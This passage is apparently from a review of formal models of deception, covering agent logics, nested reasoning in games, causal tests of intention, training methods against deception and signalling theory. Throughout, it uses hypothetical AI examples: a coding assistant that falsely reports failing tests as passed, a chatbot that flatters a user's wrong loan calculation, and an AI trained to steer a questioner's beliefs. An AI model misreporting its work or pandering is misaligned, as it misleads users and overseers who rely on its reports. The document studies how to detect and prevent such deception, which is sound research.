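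The later model adds these but loses some of the earlier one's distinctions. When Donald expects a deception to work, he follows a rule for answering questions: he gives the answer that leads Ivan to the desired belief, whether or not he believes it himself. In the car sale, this means he lies. If he believed that the car was safe but had another reason to think it a bad buy, he would mislead Ivan with a truth under the same rule. If he had never checked whether it was safe, his statement would be bullshit by the logicians' definition. The single goal of making Ivan believe that he should buy the car can thus lead to a lie, a misleading truth or bullshit.

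The half-truth formula of Sakama and colleagues requires the sender to believe that the receiver will infer q from p. Donald uses that belief to find p. A sales assistant built the same way would search for something to say about the phone that would lead the customer to think it reliable, and the assistant's stored beliefs would show whether the selective advert was deliberate.

### Two theories of how people deceive

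The 2019 model borrows from two theories of human communication. One is Information Manipulation Theory 2, which McCornack and colleagues published in 2014 to explain how speakers select and shape information. Speakers choose the pieces of information that will convey a whole meaning in the circumstances, a process called *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"). Listeners reconstruct the whole meaning from those pieces and what they already know, which is called *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"). In the selective advert, the assistant picks out the camera and the battery, and the customer concludes that the phone is good.

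Donald's search through possible answers represents the first process, and Ivan's reasoning represents the second. But Donald has only two answers to choose from, so he does little selecting. An assistant that knew twenty true facts about a phone could mention any of more than a million combinations of them, and simulating the customer's reaction to each would take a lot of computation.

Buller and Burgoon's Interpersonal Deception Theory (1996) is about the people in the conversation. Deceiving someone takes mental effort, or *cognitive load*, because the deceiver has more to keep track of. According to Sarkadi, the theory holds that more load produces more *leakage*, or cues that contradict the deceptive message, and that skilled communicators leak less because they handle the load better. The 2019 model includes trust and skill from this theory, but modelling cognitive load remains future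 work.

Leaving out cognitive load avoids a disagreement about whether lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Information Manipulation Theory 2 argues that it doesn't, and if that is right, effort can't be what gives liars away. For software, load would be the number and complexity of the operations that a deception requires. A coding assistant that falsely reports a passing test might contradict itself over a long conversation or leave a log that shows the failure. Researchers could measure whether such slips become more common as a deception gets more complicated.

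### Deeper and shallower reasoners

If Donald could reason one step further, he would realise that the sceptical Ivan believes the opposite of what Donald says, and would deceive him by telling the truth. Sarkadi pointed out this possibility in 2018. It requires a *nested belief*, which here is a belief about what Ivan believes about Donald's beliefs. Donald would have to believe that Ivan believes Donald is lying. Ivan might then work out what Donald is doing, and the reasoning could continue without end.

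In his later review, Sarkadi describes more elaborate contests, in which the target suspects a deception and pretends to be taken in. In simulations where agents reason only by adding such layers of suspicion and pretence, the agent that reasons through more layers has the advantage. But people can't add layers indefinitely, and Sarkadi suggests that a deceiver may do better to exploit something the target has never thought about.

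*Playing Along* (2026), which trains an AI "double agent" to protect information by steering a questioner's beliefs, gives a practical example of nested reasoning. One tactic it lists for the defender is to give a false answer and see whether the questioner rejects it. A rejection suggests that the questioner already knows something, and the defender can then list the remaining options in the hope that the questioner will pick the true one. The paper advises the questioner to reject answers neutrally, without hinting at what was wrong with them.

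*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies how a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one. It uses an existing framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which agents plan while uncertain about each other's beliefs. An agent at level −1 doesn't model other minds at all. An agent at level 0 assumes the other agent is at level −1, and an agent at level 1 assumes the other is at level 0.

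Their agents play the ultimatum game for twelve rounds. In each round, the sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and thinks the sender must be one of three types. Two types want to keep as much as possible, but differ in the smallest share they consider worth keeping. The third makes offers at random. The receiver does best to refuse a greedy sender's low offers until they improve, but should accept every offer from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

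A greedy sender at level 1 takes all this into account and pretends to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a greedy level −1 sender would hardly ever make. Suppose the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, and the random type makes such an offer with probability 1 in 11 and each greedy type with probability 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being random rises from about 33% to about 98%. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run, so the receiver still believes the sender is random and keeps accepting. In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, the deceptive sender kept on average 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the type of sender.

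A programmer gave Donald the desire for Ivan to hold a false belief. This sender has no built-in desire to deceive. Its goal is to make money, and it misleads the receiver because it calculates that the receiver's mistake will be profitable. This case is closer to Castelfranchi's prediction about bidding agents, and it shows that a planner with a good enough model of another agent can come to deceive in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

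### Noticing deception without understanding it

A level 0 receiver can't work out what the level 1 sender is doing, because its model doesn't include senders that model the receiver. Alon and colleagues let the receiver notice that something is wrong without explaining it. They compare the receiver to ants guarding a nest against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards may not recognise the disguise, but they could notice that the intruder eats and does no work.

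The receiver runs two checks on each type of sender it knows about. First, it checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates many series of offers, compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares their compressed sizes with that of the real series. Repetitive data shrinks more than random data, so a supposedly random sender that keeps making the same low offer will stand out. Second, the receiver checks whether it has earned about as much as it should have from that type. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers, which costs both players money.

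The sender in these simulations knows how the checks work, and the threat is enough to change its behaviour. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount, so the gap between their incomes shrinks. Under stricter settings, the greedier type of sender prefers not to play, but the receiver also mistakes a truly random sender for a fraud and refuses its money. Alon and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of 25 combinations of settings and found none that avoided this trade-off entirely.

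The same idea could help the user of a coding assistant. The user in the first section expected the assistant to report "passed" in about 72.5% of runs. At that rate, twenty such reports in a row would occur by chance about once in 600 tries, so the user would have reason to check a log even without a theory about the assistant's motives. But the assistant may have become better at programming. Alon and colleagues assume that a mismatch arises only when the other agent reasons at an unexpected depth. Outside a simulation, a mismatch shows only that the receiver's model is wrong somewhere, which is a reason to investigate rather than to retaliate permanently.

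### Repetition and emotional pressure

The receivers described so far all reason carefully from what they believe, but deceivers often try to prevent that. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing tried to turn such tactics into formulas. The workshop began with 21 factors that help to deceive people. Five mainly conceal the truth, six mainly create false beliefs, and ten push people into acting without much thought. The participants chose to work on repetition through several channels, and on urgency and scarcity.

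Repeating a claim makes it seem truer, even if it is plainly false. The second hearing adds the most, and later ones add progressively less. Separate sources also make a claim more persuasive, because people look for corroboration. During the Second World War, for example, the Allies used dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and planted leaks to mislead the German command about where the D-day landings would take place. The workshop therefore proposed that repetitions from one source should strengthen a belief logarithmically, while each additional source should multiply the effect.

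One of the resulting formulas doesn't fit that proposal. It combines the number of messages, their spacing and the number of channels into a single score, with the number of messages squared. If twice as many messages arrive through the same channels with the same spread over time, the score quadruples, although the research that Masters and colleagues cite would predict a much smaller increase.

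For urgency, the participants adopted an existing formula that had fitted the judgements of 197 people better than two alternatives:

time pressure = J((time needed − time available) / time needed),

where J converts the result to a rating scale, for example from 0 to 10. Suppose the mother in the cloned-voice case thinks that she would need an hour to check the story, and the caller gives her fifteen minutes. The fraction is 45/60, or 0.75. The same formula works for scarcity if amounts replace times. What counts is how much time people think they have, so a fraudster can raise the pressure just by talking about a deadline. Masters and colleagues also list trust, ego, guilt and greed as possible triggers of poor decisions, and suggest that measuring stress directly, for instance through heart rate, might predict such decisions better.

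The paper proposes a program that would simulate a fallible person receiving the same messages as the user and warn the user when that person would be likely to be deceived. It gives formulas for the program but reports no test of them. A warning based on urgency would also go off in a real emergency. If a mother gets a call saying her son has had an accident, he may really need help within fifteen minutes. The program would detect the pressure, but she would still have to find out whether the call was genuine.

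### Does deception need one large model?

The cloned-voice call involves a false belief about who is speaking, trust in a familiar voice, and time pressure, and none of the models above covers all three. Sarkadi argued in 2024 that AI researchers generally isolate one aspect of deception and lose sight of how it interacts with the others. He calls this *reductionism* and compares it to explaining thought through the chemistry of neurons alone. Logics of lying leave out degrees of trust. Models of strategy find the best move without representing what the agents know. Robots that deceive people in laboratories have little capacity for reasoning or complex communication.

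Sarkadi proposes DAMAS, a framework for simulating deception with many interacting agents. It would represent the agents' surroundings, what they believe about the world and each other, and how messages and events change those beliefs. It would include both detailed models of conversations, like Donald and Ivan's, and models of whole populations. Researchers could add new kinds of agent without rebuilding the rest, and the software would explain its results in terms that intelligence analysts could use to compare explanations of a suspected deception. Sarkadi labels the paper work in progress. It sets out design principles and identifies existing models that could become parts of DAMAS, but DAMAS is not a working system, and no results show that it would explain deception better than the separate models do.

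The charge of reductionism is partly right, because parts sometimes have to be studied together. When Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a way to detect deception, the sender changed how it deceived. Someone who modelled the sender alone would have predicted a run of very low offers, and testing the detector only on those offers would have overestimated how much deception it catches.

But that was still a small model, with two players and one game, which made the effect easy to trace. The car sale is also small enough that anyone can follow its six steps, see that Ivan buys the unsafe car because he believes the opposite of what he hears, and ask whether real sceptics do that. In a simulation with thousands of agents and dozens of rules, the same assumption could produce a striking result about scepticism in society, and few people would find the cause. A large model inherits the assumptions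 of all its parts, which is a problem for Sarkadi's hope that DAMAS could make the analysis of deception free of bias.

A fuller model would also be harder to measure, because it would need values for cognitive load, leakage and emotional pressure in addition to the three numbers in the car-sale model that nobody has measured. Its designers would have to decide whether lying requires extra effort, since the two communication theories disagree about it. A more modest approach would be to add cognitive load to Donald and Ivan first and see whether it changes the outcome often enough to be worth measuring.

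## How can an intention to deceive be read from behaviour?

Donald's intention to deceive is easy to find because a programmer wrote it into his list of desires. Most current AI systems acquire their behaviour through training and contain no such list. A single misleading act doesn't establish intent either, since the two coins that Shkolnikov describes can produce an announcement that looks just like a plan to deceive. Causal accounts of intention are based instead on how behaviour would change in different circumstances. The coins would fall the same way even if concealment achieved nothing, whereas a deceiver has no reason to go on deceiving once the goal is guaranteed.

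### A defender that bluffs

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this idea to a small war game. A defender is strong or weak, and either defends its position or retreats. An attacker sees the defender's action but not its strength, and decides whether to attack.

They draw the game as a causal diagram with three kinds of variable. A *chance variable* is one that no player controls, a *decision variable* is a player's choice, and a *utility variable* is a player's payoff. Arrows show which variables influence which others. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the player knows that variable's value when choosing.

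| Variable | Kind | Possible values | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's strength | Chance | Strong (90%), weak (10%) | Nothing |
| Defender's action | Decision | Defend, retreat | Defender's strength |
| Attacker's action | Decision | Attack, hold back | Defender's action |
| Defender's payoff | Utility | 0 to 3 | Defender's strength, both actions |
| Attacker's payoff | Utility | 0 or 1 | Defender's strength, attacker's action |

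The defender gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending when it is strong or retreating when it is weak. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone.

A *policy* is a rule that tells a player what to do in each situation. Suppose the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, which makes this pair of policies a *Nash equilibrium*. A weak defender gets 2 points for defending but would get only 1 for retreating, because a retreat would provoke an attack. An attacker that sees a defence is probably facing a strong defender, so it does best to hold back.

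### The three conditions

Under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

They define belief by behaviour too. A player believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. For example, an attacker falsely believes that a weak defender is strong if it holds back, as it would if it could see that the defender was strong, but would attack if it could see that the defender was weak.

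The defender does the same thing whether it is strong or weak, so it does not believe that it is strong. By the same reasoning, it does not believe that it is weak, even though it can see that it is weak. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, sets the stricter requirement that the deceiver privately keep an accurate representation of the facts. The defender's actions in this game would not reveal such a representation.

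The bluff succeeds by preventing an attack. To test whether the weak defender intends to deceive, we can assume that the attacker will not attack whether or not the defender bluffs, and check whether the defender still has a reason to bluff.

| Weak defender's action | Payoff if the attacker reacts to what it sees | Payoff if the attacker never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend (bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 |

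Once there is no danger of attack, the defender does better to retreat. It was bluffing to prevent the attack, so it intentionally caused the attacker's decision not to attack. All three conditions therefore hold.

The definition does not require the sender to say anything false, or to say anything at all, so it can cover the selective advert without the long formula the logicians needed for a half-truth. But it also has two odd consequences.

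A defender that always defends gives no information, like an assistant that reports "passed" every time. An attacker that knows this policy should still put the probability that the defender is strong at 0.9, which is correct given what it knows. The definition counts the attacker as deceived because it holds back, as it would if it were certain that the defender was strong. The bluff might be more accurately called negative deception, since it only kept the attacker from learning the truth.

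The definition also doesn't require the sender to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer has misread a review and wrongly thinks that a phone is waterproof, and wouldn't buy it otherwise. A sales assistant who knows that it isn't waterproof offers a discount, and the customer buys it. All three conditions hold, because the assistant intentionally caused the purchase, the customer has a false belief about the phone, and the assistant doesn't share that belief. Yet the discount misled nobody. The assistant may be at fault for not correcting the customer, but that is different from claiming that the phone is waterproof. The causal connective that Sakama and colleagues use between the lie and the belief would distinguish these cases.

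### Training an agent not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train senders in two games. They kept the receiver's policy fixed while the sender learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

The war game was one of the two. In the other, the sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2, all equally likely) and reports a number to the receiver, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. If the sender misreports only then, its reports are true 90% of the time, so the receiver does best to believe them. This is a clearer deception than the war game because a false report raises the probability the receiver gives the wrong number from about 0.33 to 0.9.

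The researchers compared two methods of preventing deception with training without safeguards. One method, *path-specific objectives*, removes the arrow from the sender's action to the receiver's decision during training, so the sender cannot learn to influence the receiver. The other, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes.

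| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Learned the best policy, which is deceptive | Learned the best policy, which is deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Learned the best honest policy | Learned nothing useful |
| Shielding | Learned the best honest policy | Learned the best honest policy |

Removing the arrow works in the war game because the defender still gets a point for the action that suits its strength. In the betting game, the sender can earn points only by influencing the receiver, so removing the arrow prevents honest communication as well as deception. An assistant trained this way could not learn to teach or warn anyone.

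In the war game, the defender earns 2.9 points on average by always defending and 2.8 by following the honest policy. A sender under ordinary training will learn to bluff to gain the extra 0.1 points.

Sahbane and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept. Each game has one round, and anyone can work out the best policies without training. Shielding needs an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation could become impractical in a larger game. The checking program must also be given the payoffs and what each player can see, which nobody could write down completely for a chatbot and its users.

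### Side effects

The intention test builds on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). An agent intends to affect an outcome if some alternative action would be at least as good were that outcome guaranteed to turn out as it would under the chosen action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives an example of how this excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. But he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

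Sometimes no single result explains an action. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. Both definitions therefore look for the smallest set of results that would together remove the reason for acting. The set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

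The definitions differ over which result the agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say it must be the best result the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object, using the example of a recommender system that is rewarded when a user watches a video, and rewarded most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends only the result where the user falls asleep, even though it can't make anyone do so. Ward and colleagues count only results that the agent believes it can influence, so under their definition the system intends users to watch videos in the ordinary way because of its recommendations.

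Courts are less forgiving about side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes *direct* intent, which covers aims and the necessary means to them, from *oblique* intent, which covers side effects the agent knows are almost certain. Its main example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to claim the insurance. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) considers a version in which the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the plan succeeds, which is enough for oblique intent. A court could establish this without knowing how much the man valued the money or the passengers' lives.

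When a false belief is a means to the sender's end, as it often is, the belief counts as directly intended, but its falsity may still be a side effect. For example, an assistant that says "passed" to get its work accepted would gain just as much if the tests had passed. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this difficulty by tying the intention to the receiver's decision. English law takes a similar approach. According to Ashton, the civil wrong of deceit requires a statement of fact that the speaker knows is false, an intention that the other person act on it, and harm to that person from doing so. He cites a legal scholar's view that oblique intent would satisfy the intention requirement. The selective advert would not count as deceit, because it makes no false statement.

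One clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad. Under it, an agent counts as aiming at a result if it had an alternative less likely to cause that result. Ashton compares this to how courts infer an aim when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But Bob could have left his garage alone, so by this clause he directly intended to destroy Alice's car, and the distinction between direct and oblique intent disappears. Applied to messages, the clause would make almost any foreseeable misunderstanding intentional whenever the sender could have been clearer.

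### Choosing the comparison

Whether an agent intends something also depends on which alternatives the test includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents instead. If the test compares the job he took with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If it compares the two jobs, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

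The same problem arises in the war game, where the test's result depends on which alternative policy is available. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the honest policy would average 3.0 points and always defending would average 2.9. The honest policy would be better, so the test identifies preventing an attack as the defender's reason for always defending. Suppose instead that the only alternative were to retreat every time. That would average 2.1 points even without an attack, because strong defenders do better to defend. The defender would still prefer to defend, so the test would not identify preventing an attack as its reason, although its behaviour is exactly the same.

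It makes sense to compare deception with an honest policy, since we want to know why the sender didn't follow it. But there can be several honest policies. A sales assistant could list everything wrong with a phone, mention only the unreliable screen, or decline to recommend the phone. Comparing the assistant's behaviour with each of these might lead us to different conclusions about what the assistant was trying to achieve.

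The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him, but if a single variable covers both, that person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model.

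### When nobody knows the system's goals

The payoffs in the war game are known. For systems whose goals are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test. The tester guarantees a result whatever the system does, then checks whether the system changes its behaviour. A change is evidence that the system intended the result. They prove that this test agrees with their payoff-based definition if the system always responds optimally to changes and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

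The test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent kept going to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to get the coin. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed equally to be pursuing the coin.

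Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana". When the user said the word unprompted, GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation, but when the user said "apple", it carried on. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. It refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it, so the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

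Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have either revealed what the instructions were for or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Researchers can move a coin in a video game without telling the agent anything else, but they can't tell a language model that a result is guaranteed without also giving it new information. The exchanges are demonstrations and don't measure how often GPT-4 responds in these ways.

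Very simple systems can also pass the test. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but would leave it off if something else kept the room warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for those that more closely resemble rational agents.

### Ulterior motives

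*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) argues that an *ulterior motive*, rather than an intention to deceive, distinguishes deception. People normally expect each other to say what they believe is true, and a speaker has an ulterior motive when another goal takes priority over that norm. The speaker's motive and beliefs together give a simple way to classify what they say.

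| The speaker thinks the statement is… | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| false | Lie | Slip of the tongue |
| neither true nor false, having no opinion | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| true | Misleading truth | Sincere statement, perhaps mistaken |

They also describe *pandering*, in which the speaker says what the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true.

This avoids some of the trouble logicians had with intention. The woman who gets rid of a salesman with a story about the stove has an ulterior motive whether or not she wants him to believe it. A listener can also suspect an ulterior motive without identifying it. A doctor whose patient asks for an addictive painkiller needs to judge whether the patient has an undisclosed purpose, but not whether the patient plans to take the pills or sell them.

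The account depends on which norms apply. Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, describe a man who tells his friend "you are a great singer" because he puts politeness ahead of truthfulness. They treat politeness as another ordinary norm of conversation, and reserve "deception proper" for motives that override such norms. The compliment therefore seems not to count as deception proper, even though the friend later embarrasses himself at an audition. The defender's bluff in the war game is awkward for the opposite reason. It may not break any norm, because nobody expects an army to be open about its weakness, yet it meets all three conditions of the causal definition.

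Bridewell and Isaac leave the listener to infer the motive from whatever evidence is available. The counterfactual test could provide some of that evidence. If a car dealer praises a car's wheels to draw attention away from its engine, he should lose interest in the wheels once the buyer has signed.

### The false test report and the flattering answer

In the false test report example, the chance variable is whether the tests pass, and the two decisions are what the assistant reports and whether the user accepts the work. If the user would have rejected the work after seeing the tests fail, then accepting it shows that the user falsely believes they passed.

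To test the assistant's intention, researchers could run the same task many times and, in half the runs, tell the assistant that the user will accept the work whatever it reports. If it then reports failures, it was probably saying "passed" to get the work accepted. Since the extra sentence might change its behaviour for some other reason, they should also try a sentence that guarantees something irrelevant, as the word "apple" did in the GPT-4 experiment.

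Under the causal definition, an assistant that misread the log isn't deceiving anyone if it would have reported any failure it noticed. An assistant that never opened the log is deceiving the user if it says "passed" to get the work accepted.

If the assistant still says "passed" when its work is guaranteed to be accepted, the false report may be a habit, perhaps one that training produced by rewarding accepted work. The reward would then explain the false reports, even though the assistant no longer responds to whether they succeed. Testing the finished system would not reveal the reward's role, so researchers would have to train another copy without the reward and see whether it still made false reports.

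To test the flattering answer, researchers could tell the chatbot that the user has already submitted a top rating. If it now points out the mistake in the loan calculation, it was probably agreeing in order to win approval. They could check whether it can find the mistake by giving it the same calculation without any sign of what the user hopes to hear. Finding the mistake then wouldn't prove that the chatbot believed the calculation was wrong during the original conversation, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes, a change of context can easily change what a language model appears to believe.

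Even if the chatbot was seeking approval, the causal definition's result depends on which of the user's decisions is considered. If the decision is how highly to rate the answer, the chatbot intended to influence it, and the user's false belief about the loan helped. But the chatbot may have had no stake in whether the user took out the loan, which would make that choice a side effect. The chatbot could still have obliquely intended that choice, but only if it could foresee that the user would almost certainly take out the loan. Isaac and Bridewell would classify the answer as pandering in either case, unless agreeing with users counts as one of the chatbot's ordinary norms, as it might if a developer trained the chatbot to be agreeable.

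## Can a signal deceive when no one intends it to?

A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* can copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male flies over to mate, she eats him. *Deception: A Functional Account* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2018) collects many such cases, including capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to distract dominant members of the group and get at the food, and harmless hog-nosed snakes that behave like venomous ones. A monkey may want others to believe there is a predator, but a firefly almost certainly has no view about what the male thinks. Biologists call her flash deceptive anyway. If they are right, deception does not require intention, and researchers might be able to tell whether an AI system deceives its users without first settling whether it intends anything.

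### The sender-receiver game

Philosophers study such cases with a model that David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes a sender who can see the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver who can act but sees only the signs. The state of the world and the receiver's act determine what the sender and receiver each gain. A signal has no meaning in advance, and it carries information only because senders use it more often in some states than in others.

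Lewis considered players who want the same outcome. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms extended this to players whose interests conflict, and defined deception in such games. On his definition, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the state that holds or raises the probability of one that doesn't. It deceives if senders systematically send such misinformation, and doing so benefits them and harms the receiver. Skyrms wanted a theory that would cover even bacteria, so his probabilities describe how often each state occurs with each signal, whether or not the receiver has beliefs. To measure benefit and harm, he compares what each party gets with what it would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

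Fiddler crabs provide a simple two-state example. A crab that loses its large claw grows a new one that looks similar but is weaker, and it may use this claw to frighten rivals. Suppose 100 crabs are defending burrows. Forty have strong claws and 60 have weak ones, but 10 of the weak claws are regrown and look strong. A rival gains 10 points by attacking a weak crab and loses 10 by attacking a strong one.

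A rival that couldn't see the claw would do best to attack, because the probability of a strong claw is only 0.4 and an attack gains 2 points on average. But 40 of the 50 claws that look strong really are strong, so seeing one raises that probability to 0.8. An attack would then lose 6 points on average, so the rival retreats. If the claw is regrown, the signal has doubled the probability the rival assigns to a false belief, that the claw is strong. The weak crab keeps a burrow it would have lost to a better-informed rival, and the rival forgoes the 10 points it would have gained by attacking. All of Skyrms's conditions hold, even though the rival responded correctly to the odds and the crab only held up a claw.

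### What counts as moving away from the truth

Skyrms's test for misinformation works well with two states but fails with three. Fallis and Lewis show this in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing. Each of the other two cups now has a 1/2 probability of hiding the ball, up from 1/3. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up. By Skyrms's test you have received misinformation, even though you have only ruled out a wrong answer.

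Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. One way to measure this is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. Before you turn over the cup, your score is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.67. Afterwards it is (1/2)² + (1/2)², or 0.5. A lower score is better, so your probabilities have become more accurate. Specialists disagree about which measure of accuracy is right, but Fallis and Lewis report that all the measures show an improvement in the cup example.

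The repair has an awkward consequence for the firefly. Suppose on a given night a male has no female nearby with probability 0.9, a *Photinus* female (a mate) with probability 0.08 and a *Photuris* female (a predator) with probability 0.02. Both kinds of female always flash. When he sees a flash, he knows a female is there, and the probabilities become 0.8 for a mate and 0.2 for a predator. If the flash came from a predator, the probability he assigns to the truth has risen tenfold, and his Brier score has improved. Fallis and Lewis accept that once the mimicry is well established, the predator's flash is sneaky but not deceptive.

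That is hard to accept, and it depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The male needs to know whether a mate is there. If the only two states are "mate" and "no mate", the flash raises his probability for "mate", which is false, from 0.08 to 0.8, and by any measure he is further from the truth. The same problem would arise with a chatbot, whose answer might improve a user's beliefs about a medicine in general but make their belief about whether it is safe to take with alcohol much less accurate. Anyone who applies an accuracy test therefore has to choose the question first, and the receiver's decision seems the natural guide.

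### Benefit, accident and history

A definition of deception that doesn't require intention needs another way to separate deception from mistakes, and Skyrms uses the sender's benefit. Fallis and Lewis argue that his way of measuring benefit counts some accidents as deception. They imagine a species in which half the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious, and the males choose where to mate. A male does best on land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one. The beach is an acceptable compromise with either.

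Amphibious females sometimes give the call that terrestrial females use more often, and the male then heads for dry land. An amphibious female gets 4 points from this. Skyrms counts her as benefiting because she would have got nothing if the male had known what she was. But a call that both kinds of female use equally often would have sent him to the beach and given her 12 points without misleading him. Her average over all the calls she makes is 4.5. In the usual model of evolution, calls that score below the average become rarer, so the misleading call, which may always have been a mistake, would tend to disappear.

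Fallis and Lewis require that the sender's benefit explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. They don't require that the receiver lose, because the receiver's loss wouldn't explain this. Their account therefore also allows for white lies that benefit the receiver. They don't offer a complete formula, because a benefit could sustain a signal in several ways.

Godfrey-Smith had suggested a different criterion, that the deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine it if they became common. This fits the crab example, because if all 60 weak crabs had regrown claws, rivals could no longer infer strength from a strong-looking claw and would go back to attacking. But Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which the receiver has a safe compromise and responds the same way however often the sender misleads him. Someone with no better coding assistant might be in a similar position.

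Artiga and Paternotte think that benefit doesn't belong in the definition of deception. People sometimes tell lies that harm themselves and help someone else, and we still call them lies. An animal could in principle do the same, for example by using an existing alarm call for a new kind of predator, drawing attention to itself while its relatives flee from the wrong danger but survive. Artiga and Paternotte admit they found no case of this in nature.

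They define deception by *function* instead, meaning the effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist because they pump. An act or trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. The firefly's flash exists because it fooled males in the past. A monkey that gives an alarm call after mistaking a shadow for a leopard also misinforms its group, but this is an error rather than deception, because such calls exist for the true warnings they usually gave. In people, an intention can supply the function, so one definition covers both fireflies and people. The idea has also influenced work on human deception. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits arguments by Fallis and by Artiga and Paternotte with changing its author's plan to treat deception as a kind of manipulation.

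Artiga and Paternotte also object to the focus on signals. A passion flower that looks like butterfly eggs deters butterflies whose larvae would eat it, but it isn't signalling in the biologists' usual sense, because the butterflies didn't evolve to respond to the flower. *Deception as Mimicry* builds on this objection to argue that signalling games suggest the wrong kind of definition of deception. The objection matters less for AI systems that mislead through messages, though a cloned voice works much like the flower, by resembling something people already respond to.

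The functional account extends to AI, with training in place of natural selection. If developers rewarded a model's answers and certain answers became more common as a result, the effect that earned the reward is a reasonable candidate for the function of those answers. But this definition is based on a signal's history, not on how much a user suffers now. Artiga and Paternotte hold that if a sudden mutation caused part of a population to misuse a signal, this would be a collective error until selection had favoured it. By the same reasoning, a false test report that a model produces by chance is an error, while an identical report from a model whose training rewarded such reports is deception, even though both mislead users equally.

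### Lying, deception and damage as separate questions

The economist Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) separates lying, deception and damage, which these definitions combine. It bases lying on the accepted meaning of words, deception on what the receiver comes to believe, and damage on what the receiver then does.

| Term | Sobel's test | In the false test report |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The accepted meaning of the message excludes what the sender takes to be true | The assistant says "passed" after reading that the tests failed |
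| Deception | Another available message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth | "Failed" would have left the user better informed |
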